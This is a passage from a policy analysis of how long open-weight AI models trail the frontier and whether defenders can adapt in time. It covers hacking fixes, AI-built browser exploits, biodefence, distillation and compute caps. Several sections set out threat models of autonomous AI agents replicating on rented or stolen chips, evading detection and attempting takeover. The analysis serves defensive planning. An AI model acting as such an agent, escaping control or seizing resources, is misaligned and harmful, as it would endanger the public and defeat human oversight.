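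A researcher who develops control techniques offered a different defence in the comments. The researcher argued that it is better for some developers, preferably the most powerful, to control their AI even if others do not, because the controlled AIs can defend against the uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources. This defence does not need the fourth premise, because it accepts that dangerous open models may exist. It is most convincing for a takeover, which the controlled AIs would have time to resist, and much less convincing for a single attack that succeeds before anyone responds.

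Another commenter wanted to stop open releases before models could fully replicate and adapt by themselves, and believed there would still be enough time between that point and a takeover. The 2026 tests suggest that open models have begun to gain the ability to replicate, at least against easy targets.

### How far would a shortage of computers restrict open-weight agents?

Publishing a model's weights doesn't give people the computers to run it. A commenter on the same post suggested that weaker groups with open models would therefore remain far behind those who own large data centres, but acknowledged that getting instructions for a weapon and some help in the laboratory would take very little computing.

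A single hacking attack is also cheap. AISI estimated that a long attempt to hack a simulated network in its earlier tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A shortage of chips would hardly restrict an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

Self-sustaining copies need more, because they have to keep paying for the chips they run on. Air and colleagues estimate that the chip that ran Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. A thousand such chips would cost about $9 million to $18 million a year. A model the size of GLM-5.3 needs about ten stronger chips, which together rent for around $1,000 a day, so a thousand installations would cost about $365 million a year. Each installation could run several agents at once, which lowers the cost per agent. Stolen computers cost the attacker nothing, but few machines on the internet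 have suitable chips, and using them heavily may attract attention.

Lack of computing power would be the main obstacle to a takeover. Leading developers train models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and could use many of them to find and counter a hostile agent. An agent with a thousand rented chips would have fewer copies than its opponents, and each would be less capable. It could make up for this only if its opponents were slow to notice it, or if attacking were much easier than defending.

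## Can defenders make older capabilities harmless in time?

Defenders have used frontier AI to find and fix many software flaws before attackers could download a comparable model. But fixes often reach users too late, and some equipment never gets them. Open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months, which is less time than most biological defences take to put in place. It isn't clear which defences would be enough against autonomous agents.

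### When the adaptation buffer opens and closes

Toner describes the adaptation buffer as the period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it. It opens with a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and closes when the capability becomes widely available. A good forecast may come before any model has the capability, so the buffer can be longer than the diffusion lag. If W is the warning time before the capability first appears at the frontier and L is the diffusion lag, the length of the buffer is

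B = W + L

Suppose testers foresee a hacking ability three months before a frontier model has it, and an open-weight model has it six months after the frontier model does. Defenders then have nine months to prepare. If testers instead notice the ability two months after the frontier model comes out, W is −2 and defenders have four months.

Toner wants to lengthen both parts. Modest restrictions increase L, as when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview private for a while. Better forecasts increase W, and she praises AI companies for running trials of how much their models help people with biological work, because such trials show which capabilities are coming. Unlike restrictions, forecasting doesn't limit anyone's access to AI, but it gains time only if somebody acts on the forecast.

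She thinks the buffer has already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. She cites OpenAI's early 2025 safety report on its Deep Research tool, in which the company said its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. If she is right, governments have had more than a year and a half to prepare.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while taking its existence and spread as given. It describes five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Limits on frontier models act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three through avoidance (making dangerous use harder or less attractive), defence (making such use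 less likely to succeed) and remedy (limiting the damage afterwards).

One of their cases is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Governments could discourage attempts through agreements to trace and prosecute the attackers across borders. Grid operators could use AI to find and fix their own flaws, and share warnings with one another. If the power failed anyway, backup generators would keep hospitals running, and engineers who had practised restarting the grid could restore it sooner. The benefits multiply:

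Expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

Halving all three would cut the expected harm to an eighth, even if every terrorist had the model.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. They note that society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. If an open-weight model is six months behind the frontier, defenders have time for perhaps one cycle.

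### Can a stronger model cancel a weaker one?

Some people reply that old capabilities are harmless as long as defenders have newer ones. In Toner's examples, defenders would use GPT-6 to stop hackers who have GPT-5, or use Claude 5 to develop vaccines against viruses engineered with Claude 4. This works only if defenders have access to the better model, can turn its advantage into protection, and can get that protection to the people at risk before the attack reaches them. A commenter on her essay makes a similar point, writing that "automation isn't automatic".

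Software is the most favourable case for defenders. Frontier models have a clear lead. GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, according to jyn's *a year to fix security*, while GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. Defenders can also use a model directly to find and remove flaws in their own code.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that using AI to find flaws will eventually favour defence. Attackers have had an advantage because they can spend months of expensive human work looking for a single flaw that automated tools would miss. If AI makes every flaw cheap to find, defenders can find them too. Mozilla's engineers knew of no kind of flaw that people could find and Mythos Preview could not. They also had not seen it find any that an elite human researcher could not. The second finding is encouraging because defenders would never finish if each new model revealed entirely new kinds of flaw.

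But defenders have to be very thorough. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, defenders fix 95 of them, and an attacker with an older model has an independent 50% chance of finding each of the rest. The attacker then has a 97% chance of finding at least one. If defenders fix 99, the chance is still 50%. Several layers of protection help. If an attack needs two flaws instead of one, the attacker's chance falls to 81% when five remain and to zero when one remains.

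### What Glasswing and Daybreak have fixed

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. The project worked best for organisations that control their own code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with the model's help, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 using Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla employs engineers who can change Firefox, and Firefox updates itself. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join the original 50 or so.

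Progress was much slower in open-source software that volunteers maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic said this number was low partly because most of the reports were recent and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But it acknowledged that people could not check reports and write fixes as fast as the model found flaws. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

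The backlog has grown since then. The table uses Anthropic's count of findings in May and the number of fixes that Openwall (2026) copied from Anthropic's dashboard. The later figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The table covers flaws of every severity, including many that are still unconfirmed.

| Date in 2026 | Findings in open-source projects | Marked as fixed |
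|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

These results understate what Glasswing achieved, although VulnCheck, a security company, calls them damning. The table leaves out the partners' own software, and Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the table's total. VulnCheck also counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed on Anthropic's list. Attackers are known to have used only two of them. VulnCheck infers that the flaws were of little use to attackers, but some may have gone unused because defenders fixed them first.

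Many reports also waste the maintainers' time. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 25 of them by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and the other six were low severity (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

Another 1,654 of Anthropic's findings were duplicates. Some of these flaws may already have been fixed after someone else reported them. But if several defenders find the same flaw, an attacker with a similar model may find it too.

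OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, puts more emphasis on fixing flaws. *Daybreak* (2026) reported in June that people had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed since March, and that OpenAI's software had automatically judged over 500,000 more to be fixed. These numbers can't be compared with Anthropic's, because OpenAI doesn't report how serious the flaws were and the numbers come from some 30,000 collections of code, many presumably belonging to customers who were fixing their own software.

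OpenAI pays security experts to check findings and prepare fixes before they reach the maintainers of open-source projects. Its *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 issues across 65 projects, with 661 fixes produced and 458 accepted. Maintainers accepted about 70% of the fixes, but that was only about one accepted fix for every four issues. Sending volunteers fixes seems a better use of a frontier model than sending them more reports. OpenAI is also offering $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to defenders such as local governments, community banks and infrastructure operators.

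### How a fix can help an attacker

A software fix protects the people who install it, but it can also reveal the flaw to attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong. Anyone still running the old version is then exposed, and the time until they update is called the patch gap. In open-source software, the gap can begin before users are able to update, because developers often publish the changed code before they release the finished version.

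Attackers used to need rare skills and a lot of time to turn a published fix into an exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, note that the WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft issued a fix. They gave Mythos Preview 18 published fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it built eight working exploits in about 12 hours. The first took less than an hour, whereas users had waited 18 days after that fix was published for the Firefox version containing it. The model also built eight exploits from Windows fixes, at about $2,000 each, although Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code.

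Xiao and colleagues published those results in June. In late October, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI showed that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could do similar work against the whole Firefox browser. They gave the model only information that was public when each version came out. Mozilla describes security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), but the model identified which changes mattered and chose its own method of attack, with no help after its first instructions.

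GLM-5.3 built a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack was a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer, such as one containing saved passwords, and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. None of the companies hosting the model blocked the work.

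The study has limits. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total, partly on building a realistic test environment, so a beginner could not simply have repeated it for $1,000. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, despite another $100,000 or so of computing.

Even so, the result weakens the claim that a stronger model offsets the danger from a weaker one. When a frontier model finds a flaw and developers publish the fix, the fix can reveal the flaw to someone using an older model that might never have found it by itself. Finding flaws faster can therefore increase the danger for a while, unless fixes also reach users faster. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker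 could combine them.

Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, which may still be too slow. Suppose that fixes become public at random times and each goes into the next weekly update. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit could finish before the update ships for 71% of the fixes. An attacker who needs 12 hours could do so for 93%.

Secrecy can help, but it is hard to maintain. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of coordinated work on the PHP flaws that became public in October. During that time, companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections. But attackers were already exploiting a flaw four days before the fix was due to be released. The security company Wiz had also found the flaws independently of OpenAI's partners, so they probably would not have stayed secret much longer.

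### Hospitals and equipment that nobody updates

A browser is one of the easiest things to protect because it downloads its own updates and needs only a restart. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that businesses often have to test an update before installing it, to make sure it won't crash their systems, and may have to take those systems out of service. Moody's found that vulnerabilities already under attack typically take three months to patch, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine. Attackers are far quicker. Digital Today, citing a Google report, says they used one flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure and another within 10.

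Hospitals and factories can be even slower to fix flaws. Xiao and colleagues note that medical devices and industrial controls often have fixed maintenance periods, or built-in software that only the manufacturer can change. If the manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting the device, a flaw may be impossible to fix. A frontier model can still find it, but the owner can then only isolate the device from the network, replace it or accept the risk.

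The age of an attacker's model matters little when the target runs outdated software. A model six months behind the frontier may be good enough to attack a machine whose software is ten years old. How long an old hacking capability stays dangerous therefore depends on when the last users whose failure would do serious harm update their software.

Some measures don't depend on fixing each flaw. For example, Anthropic recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed records that reveal an intruder. Programmers can also rewrite important software in languages such as Rust, which prevent many common kinds of memory error, but this doesn't help devices that nobody can update.

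### Vaccines, masks and screening

Biological defences face a different problem, because a vaccine against an unfamiliar pathogen can't be ready before somebody has identified the pathogen. In January 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. But Britain did not authorise the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, until December. Testing and manufacturing took most of those eleven months, so a frontier model that designed vaccines faster would save little time.

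The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to cut the wait for a vaccine against a new threat to 100 days. Even that is a long time in a fast outbreak. If cases kept doubling every week, ten would become about 200,000 in 100 days. Detecting the outbreak three weeks earlier would help, because the response would start with an eighth as many cases.

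Masks and other protective equipment can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. If each infected person infects R others on average, the outbreak shrinks once precautions prevent more than this share of infections:

1 − 1/R

If each infected person would otherwise infect two others on average (an R of 2), precautions have to prevent more than half of those infections for an outbreak to shrink. For an R of 4, they have to prevent more than three quarters. An attacker who used AI to make a pathogen more contagious would raise that share, but masks would still help. A government can buy masks during the adaptation buffer without waiting for a scientific discovery, and announcing the purchase doesn't show an attacker what to exploit, as a software fix can by revealing the flaw it repairs.

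Toner also suggests vaccines that protect against many related pathogens, and closer checks on who can buy key services and materials, including screening by companies that make DNA to order. She presents these ideas as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in biosecurity. Screening could begin before a new vaccine is ready, but a customer whom most companies refuse needs to find only one that doesn't check. Screening also depends on continued political support. Toner's example comes from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

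It is uncertain how much time defenders have left. Open-weight models seem to be only months behind frontier models on written biology tests, and have probably passed the scores that first led companies to add safeguards. If models become dangerous at those scores, defenders have probably run out of time. They may have more time if models become dangerous only when they can get a novice through the laboratory work, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

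### What would adapting to autonomous agents involve?

In Bernardi and colleagues' loss-of-control case, companies, governments and armies gradually hand more decisions to AI because it seems efficient, until people can no longer oversee what it does. The researchers suggest limiting automation in high-stakes work until the systems have proved trustworthy, requiring human approval for some decisions, and protecting employees who report problems. Authorities would need the power to remove an AI from an important post, much as competition regulators can break up a company.

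Those measures depend on the AI working inside an institution that can stop using it, so they would do little against an agent that runs copies of itself on stolen or rented machines. Adapting to such an agent would probably mean making its copies harder to start and quicker to find. Companies that rent out chips could check who their customers are, and banks could look for accounts that no person controls. Network owners would also have to find intruders faster than the agent could make new copies. None of this would require a new scientific discovery, but the companies involved would have to cooperate across borders.

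A stronger frontier model gives defenders an advantage, since a long struggle leaves them time to use it. But an agent could trail the frontier and still be more capable than any human investigator. People would then have to rely on frontier AI to find it, which would be safe only if that AI was under control. Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar problem inside institutions, where AI produces work too complex for people to check and people start to depend on AI auditors.

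Toner doubts that adaptation would prevent an AI takeover because people lack experience with machines smarter than themselves. Society usually gains this kind of experience through failures. For example, Britain made its roads safer for pedestrians partly through speed limits and safety campaigns, which came after many people had died. After a successful takeover, people might no longer be able to correct what went wrong.

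### Time needed and time available

The table compares the time defenders need with how long open-weight models lag behind the frontier. For hacking, defenders face a second, much shorter deadline each time somebody publishes a fix.

| Threat and defence | Time needed | Lag available | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: updating browsers | Days to weeks | 4 to 7 months, then as little as 12 hours after a fix is public | Browser makers and users |
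| Hacking: updating business systems | About 3 months | The same | Software makers and each company's technical staff |
| Hacking: protecting medical and industrial equipment | Until the next maintenance period, or never | The same | Manufacturers, hospitals and plant operators |
| Biology: developing a vaccine | 11 months in 2020, with a goal of 100 days | A few months on written tests; unknown for laboratory work | Drug companies, regulators and governments |
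| Biology: stockpiling protective equipment | Depends on funding and factories, but needs no new science | The same | Governments and employers |
| Autonomous agents: finding and removing copies | Unknown | 4 to 7 months for hacking skill, perhaps more for long tasks | Chip-rental companies, banks, network owners and governments |

Defenders keep up best when one organisation can find a problem, fix it and deliver the fix, and they fall behind when thousands of separate owners have to act. Most of those owners will never have used a frontier model. Giving more defenders access to the newest models would help more in the first case than in the second.

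The lags in the table may also be overestimates, because further training can make a published model more capable. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios, and it scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2, which had the same base model. Defences planned around the open models tested in July would have been out of date about a month later. It would be safer to plan for what a published model could do after more training, and today's frontier models are the best available guide to that.

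## Would a cap on the frontier also hold back trailing actors?

A cap on the frontier would probably slow trailing actors, because they learn a lot from the leaders, but it would not stop them. If the cap froze capability, trailing actors would have nothing better to copy, but they would gradually catch up to the best existing models. Defenders would then lose the advantage of having better AI than attackers. If the cap limited only training compute, the leaders would keep improving too.

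Developers are already discussing such limits. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* mentions that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on "pacing the frontier". Kaplan describes a related proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in which each company would promise not to pass a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough.

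### What trailing actors take from the leaders

Trailing actors train on the leaders' outputs, copy their methods and hire their staff. They also learn from each new product what is possible and where to put their effort. Even without the leaders, they would still have cheaper chips and their own research.

A freeze in capability would affect these sources of progress differently. Trailing developers could still train their models on the outputs of existing ones and get ideas from former employees of leading companies. But they would have no better models to train from, and could no longer learn from new products that an unfamiliar approach works. Chips would keep getting cheaper unless governments restricted them too.

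Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far these borrowings can make up for a shortage of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A technique that helps both sides equally leaves this gap unchanged, so the question is which techniques give the companies with less compute a larger benefit.

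Copying ideas can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, the protein model, within seven months of its release, although its makers had published limited information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies released similar models within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

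But Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models. Leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would move further ahead during that time.

That last obstacle disappears if the frontier stops moving. A follower could then spend three months on a training run without falling further behind. The leaders' experiments might still produce better methods, but under a cap on capability they could not use them to build a stronger model. Epoch AI's pessimism about followers is based on a race in which both sides keep advancing, so it is a poor guide to what would happen under a freeze.

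The record since 2023 does not show how trailing actors would do without leaders. Over that period, according to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The lag could arise because trailing actors depend on the leaders for ideas, or because they have plenty of ideas but too few chips.

### How much does distillation explain?

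Distillation helps trailing developers more than any other form of borrowing. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could cut the compute a poorer developer needs several-fold, though it calls the evidence patchy. The process can require little text. Developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its exchanges with Anthropic's Claude.

The student usually ends up worse than the teacher, and the gap grows as the student gets smaller. On AIME, a school mathematics competition, the teacher R1 scored 79.8%. A student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

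American officials give distillation a much larger role. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes it as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, partly through "transfer stations", middlemen who hide where a request comes from. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in early June 2026, and British and American testers were examining Kimi K3 in July, so if the agencies are right, a competitor can use a new frontier model's outputs to train its own model within weeks of the release.

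The advisory lists GPT-5 among the teacher models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to those models, but they do not say so. They also do not estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been without distillation, which they would need to do to support a claim about the "core" of a strategy.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes university researchers who turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to improve one of Alibaba's models. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other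 people's breakthroughs. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design as well.

Epoch AI's rough estimate falls between these positions. On a logarithmic scale, where each tripling counts equally, distillation covers about half of a tenfold gap if it saves a factor of three, and about 70% if it saves a factor of five. Either "main reason" or "one factor among several" could fairly describe that range.

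All of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, the stage that follows the expensive initial training. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions that the models could answer using tools, it rose only from 54.7 to 62.5. Post-training seems to have improved the model's ability to carry out tasks much more than its knowledge.

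In *GLM-5.3*, Lambert concludes that this is "really not a distillation story". Z.ai says it used more compute and a larger, more varied set of tasks, which fits reinforcement learning, where a model improves through trial and error. Collecting a rival's answers does not give a company the practice environments needed for that, or the systems to run them at scale. Lambert also thinks Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic test theirs for months. If so, release schedules would explain some of the apparent catching up.

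The evidence that Z.ai worked independently is weaker than this suggests. According to CyberInsider, the advisory also says that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Post-training often combines examples from a teacher model with trial and error, so Z.ai's description is consistent with its having used both. Some of its practice environments may also come from the leaders' suppliers. Lambert has heard that American data companies sell to Chinese developers, who may be buying the same environments as American laboratories.

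Whichever account is right, a freeze would not undo the borrowing that has already happened. Followers still have the answers they collected, and they can use one another's open-weight models as teachers. They also have AI that can help with the research. On PostTrainBench, which tests whether a model can carry out post-training on another model, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 and GLM-5.2 scored 31.7.

### Innovations that need large training runs

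Followers would also depend on better training methods, some of which may be hard to find or use without a lot of compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-independent innovations, which improve efficiency by a similar amount at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help a lot in large training runs but help little, or even hurt, in small ones.

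They measure the gain by comparing two models that perform equally well:

compute-equivalent gain = compute needed with the old method / compute needed with the new method

A gain of two means the new method needs half the compute. The team tried several methods on two small language models, the larger with about 165 million weights. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5. The transformer is their leading example of a compute-dependent innovation, and they estimate from its inventors' published results that it gave a gain of 20 to 50.

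Josephson (2025), a member of the team, guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far. The experiments support this only weakly. The compute-dependent methods the team tested did badly in the smaller model and only matched the old ones in the larger. The big gains come from other people's published results, and the study left out post-training, which produced all of GLM-5.3's improvement.

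Gundlach and colleagues tested the transformer's advantage by training it and an older design, the LSTM, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of about 350, but this is a very long extrapolation, since their largest transformer had only 29 million weights.

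If most algorithmic progress comes from methods whose benefit increases with scale, better methods may be a result of bigger compute budgets as well as a separate cause of improvement. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so such methods will seem to get better every year even if nobody invents anything. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress. Researchers might also overlook a good method because it looks useless in every experiment they have enough compute to run.

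This would hold back followers in two ways. They could not train at a scale where the newest methods pay off, and fewer such methods would appear for them to copy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the idea, in which capability C depends on the quality of algorithms A and training compute T:

C = min(A, T) × T

Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows, so an actor that stayed at 1% of the cap could never match a leader at the cap.

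*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests a reason to doubt that a cap would hold back trailing actors. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were planning ever larger training runs. If a cap stopped those runs from growing, they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount of compute. Many of these methods would also work for smaller developers. Epoch AI reports that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, which a limit on the size of a single training run would not restrict. Such a cap could therefore speed up progress that helps trailing actors, unless it came with limits on research.

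DeepSeek had far less compute than the leaders, but it still had enough for compute-dependent methods to work. Its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. Josephson thinks the innovations that helped V3 most were compute-dependent.

### Three scenarios for an actor with 1% of the compute

Suppose governments freeze capability at the level of the best model that anyone can train with some maximum amount of compute. A trailing actor has 1% of that compute, and the cap does not restrict it. If methods improve by the same factor *g* each year at every scale, the actor reaches the frozen level when methods are 100 times as efficient, which takes ln(100)/ln(*g*) years by the formula for falling costs.

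If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, this takes about 2.6 years. If they improve 1.5-fold a year, the upper limit implied by Gundlach and colleagues' small training runs, it takes about 11 years. If methods stop improving, the actor never reaches that level with the compute it has.

The table also shows two ways to shorten the wait. In one, the actor keeps its spending constant but buys chips that improve 1.4-fold a year. In the other, its compute stays fixed, but distillation from the frozen models cuts the compute it needs to a fifth, which is one reading of Epoch AI's "several-fold".

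| Yearly improvement in methods | Compute stays at 1% | Same budget, better chips | Compute stays at 1%, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years | 6.2 years | 7.4 years |
| None | Never | 13.7 years | Never |

The distillation column is probably optimistic for an actor this small, because small student models lose so much ability. But better chips alone would bring the actor to the frozen level in under 14 years, so keeping it below that level permanently would also require a limit on chips.

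The right value of *g* for this actor is probably between 1.5 and 6. Gundlach and colleagues found slow progress in tiny training runs, but a run with 1% of frontier compute would be much larger. Under Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP, it would use 10^25 FLOP, about what GPT-4 took and more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for R1. Transformers and other compute-dependent methods work well at that scale. But *g* could fall after a freeze, because the leaders would make fewer discoveries for others to copy. If the freeze cut the yearly improvement from sixfold to about 2.4-fold (the square root of six), the wait would double to roughly five years.

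The most important trailing actors have much more than 1% of the capped compute. A developer with a tenth of it would need about 15 months to match the frozen capability if methods became sixfold more efficient each year, and less than six years if they became 1.5-fold more efficient, even without better chips or distillation. A rich company or government could also match it without better methods by buying enough chips to reach the cap. If it published its model's weights, everyone else would have the frozen capability the same day.

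A cap that bound only the leaders would not guarantee that followers stopped on reaching it. Beyond that point, they would have no stronger model to copy or learn from and no proof that the next step works, so their progress would probably slow. But a developer not covered by the cap could keep going and become the new frontier.

### Why a cap on compute does not freeze capability

The scenarios assume that the best models stop improving, but a limit on training compute would not stop them from improving. If training methods became six times as efficient each year, a developer capped at 10^27 FLOP could, after three years, build a model that would have taken about 2 × 10^29 FLOP at the start. If they became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, the equivalent figure would be about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

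Pachocki's proposal would base limits partly on pretraining loss. Unlike a count of operations, pretraining loss reflects better methods in the first stage of training, but it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, for example, share a base model and so have the same pretraining loss. A limit based on loss alone would apply equally to both, yet GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high at building exploits. This suggests that loss needs to be combined with other measurements, as Pachocki proposes.

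If a trailing actor stayed at 1% of the leader's compute and everyone's methods improved sixfold a year, it would stay 2.6 years behind. Under a cap on compute, however, followers could add compute until they reached the cap, while the leaders could no longer add any. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to greater training compute, based on 809 models released up to March 2025. A cap would therefore gradually remove the leaders' biggest advantage and leave them with their know-how, which they already guard closely.

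### What happens to defence by better AI?

Some defenders plan to use the newest models against people who have older ones, which works only if the frontier keeps advancing. On measures without an upper limit, such as time horizon, a leader whose compute grows faster than its followers' can normally stay ahead. Under a freeze, the leader's performance stays constant, so any follower that keeps improving will eventually match it, whichever measure is used.

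Open-weight models could catch up with a capped frontier quickly. Suppose the cap took effect when the best model had a time horizon of 27 hours and the best open-weight model had one of 8.5 hours, the figures used in the earlier illustration for a six-month lag. If the best open-weight horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 27 hours in six months. If each doubling took twice as long because there were no better models to learn from, it would take a year.

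The usual way of measuring the lag would hide this. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability) from a forward-looking gap (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability). If, a year after a freeze, open models have reached the level the frontier had one month before it, the backward-looking gap will be 13 months, up from six, but the forward-looking gap may be only a few weeks.

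Hacking gives an idea of what defenders would lose under a cap. Suppose governments had frozen capability in April 2026 at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, and Z.ai had still managed to train GLM-5.3 without newer American models to learn from. By the end of August, anyone could have downloaded a model about as good at building browser exploits as the best one defenders had. In reality, the leaders had kept improving their models, and their newest ones scored more than 20 points higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench.

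Trailing actors might catch up faster in future even without a cap. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading company makes an advance that starts a new era, and the others work out what it did and catch up. In each era so far, open models have taken half as long to match the first closed model as they did in the era before. A freeze would stop the leaders from starting another era, so the others would catch up and no new gap would open.

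In return, the AI capabilities that defenders must prepare for would stop advancing. At present, every new frontier model can find flaws that the last one missed, and each fix can show attackers where to look. If capability were frozen, defenders could search their software with the best existing model until it found nothing more, and attackers with an equal model would then find little. Hospitals could replace equipment that nobody can update, and governments could stockpile masks, knowing roughly what attackers would be able to do when the work was finished. These defences depend more on time than on superior AI, so a freeze would favour them if the people responsible used the time.

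Defence against an autonomous agent would suffer more, because it depends on outwitting an opponent that keeps responding. But defenders could still have more computers. With a hundred times as many chips, they could run a hundred times as many copies of the same model, which would help them search networks for intruders.

Developers could keep their lead by restricting access to their best models while continuing to train better ones. Trailing actors could not distil models they could not query, but developers could still give selected defenders access. Lambert thinks it very likely that OpenAI and Anthropic already have far better models internally than Z.ai and Moonshot do. But for people who fear losing control of AI, this approach gives up the main benefit of a cap, because laboratories would still build the most dangerous systems internally.

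## What would controlling a fixed level of capability require?

Training a model to a given level of capability takes less compute every year, so a government that wanted to keep most people from getting a dangerous capability would have to tighten its rules every year too. At first it would monitor a few companies with huge data centres, but eventually it would have to monitor anyone with a few good chips. It could slow the fall in compute requirements by restricting research into better training methods. Or it could accept that the capability will spread, and work on making it less harmful.

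### A threshold that has to keep falling

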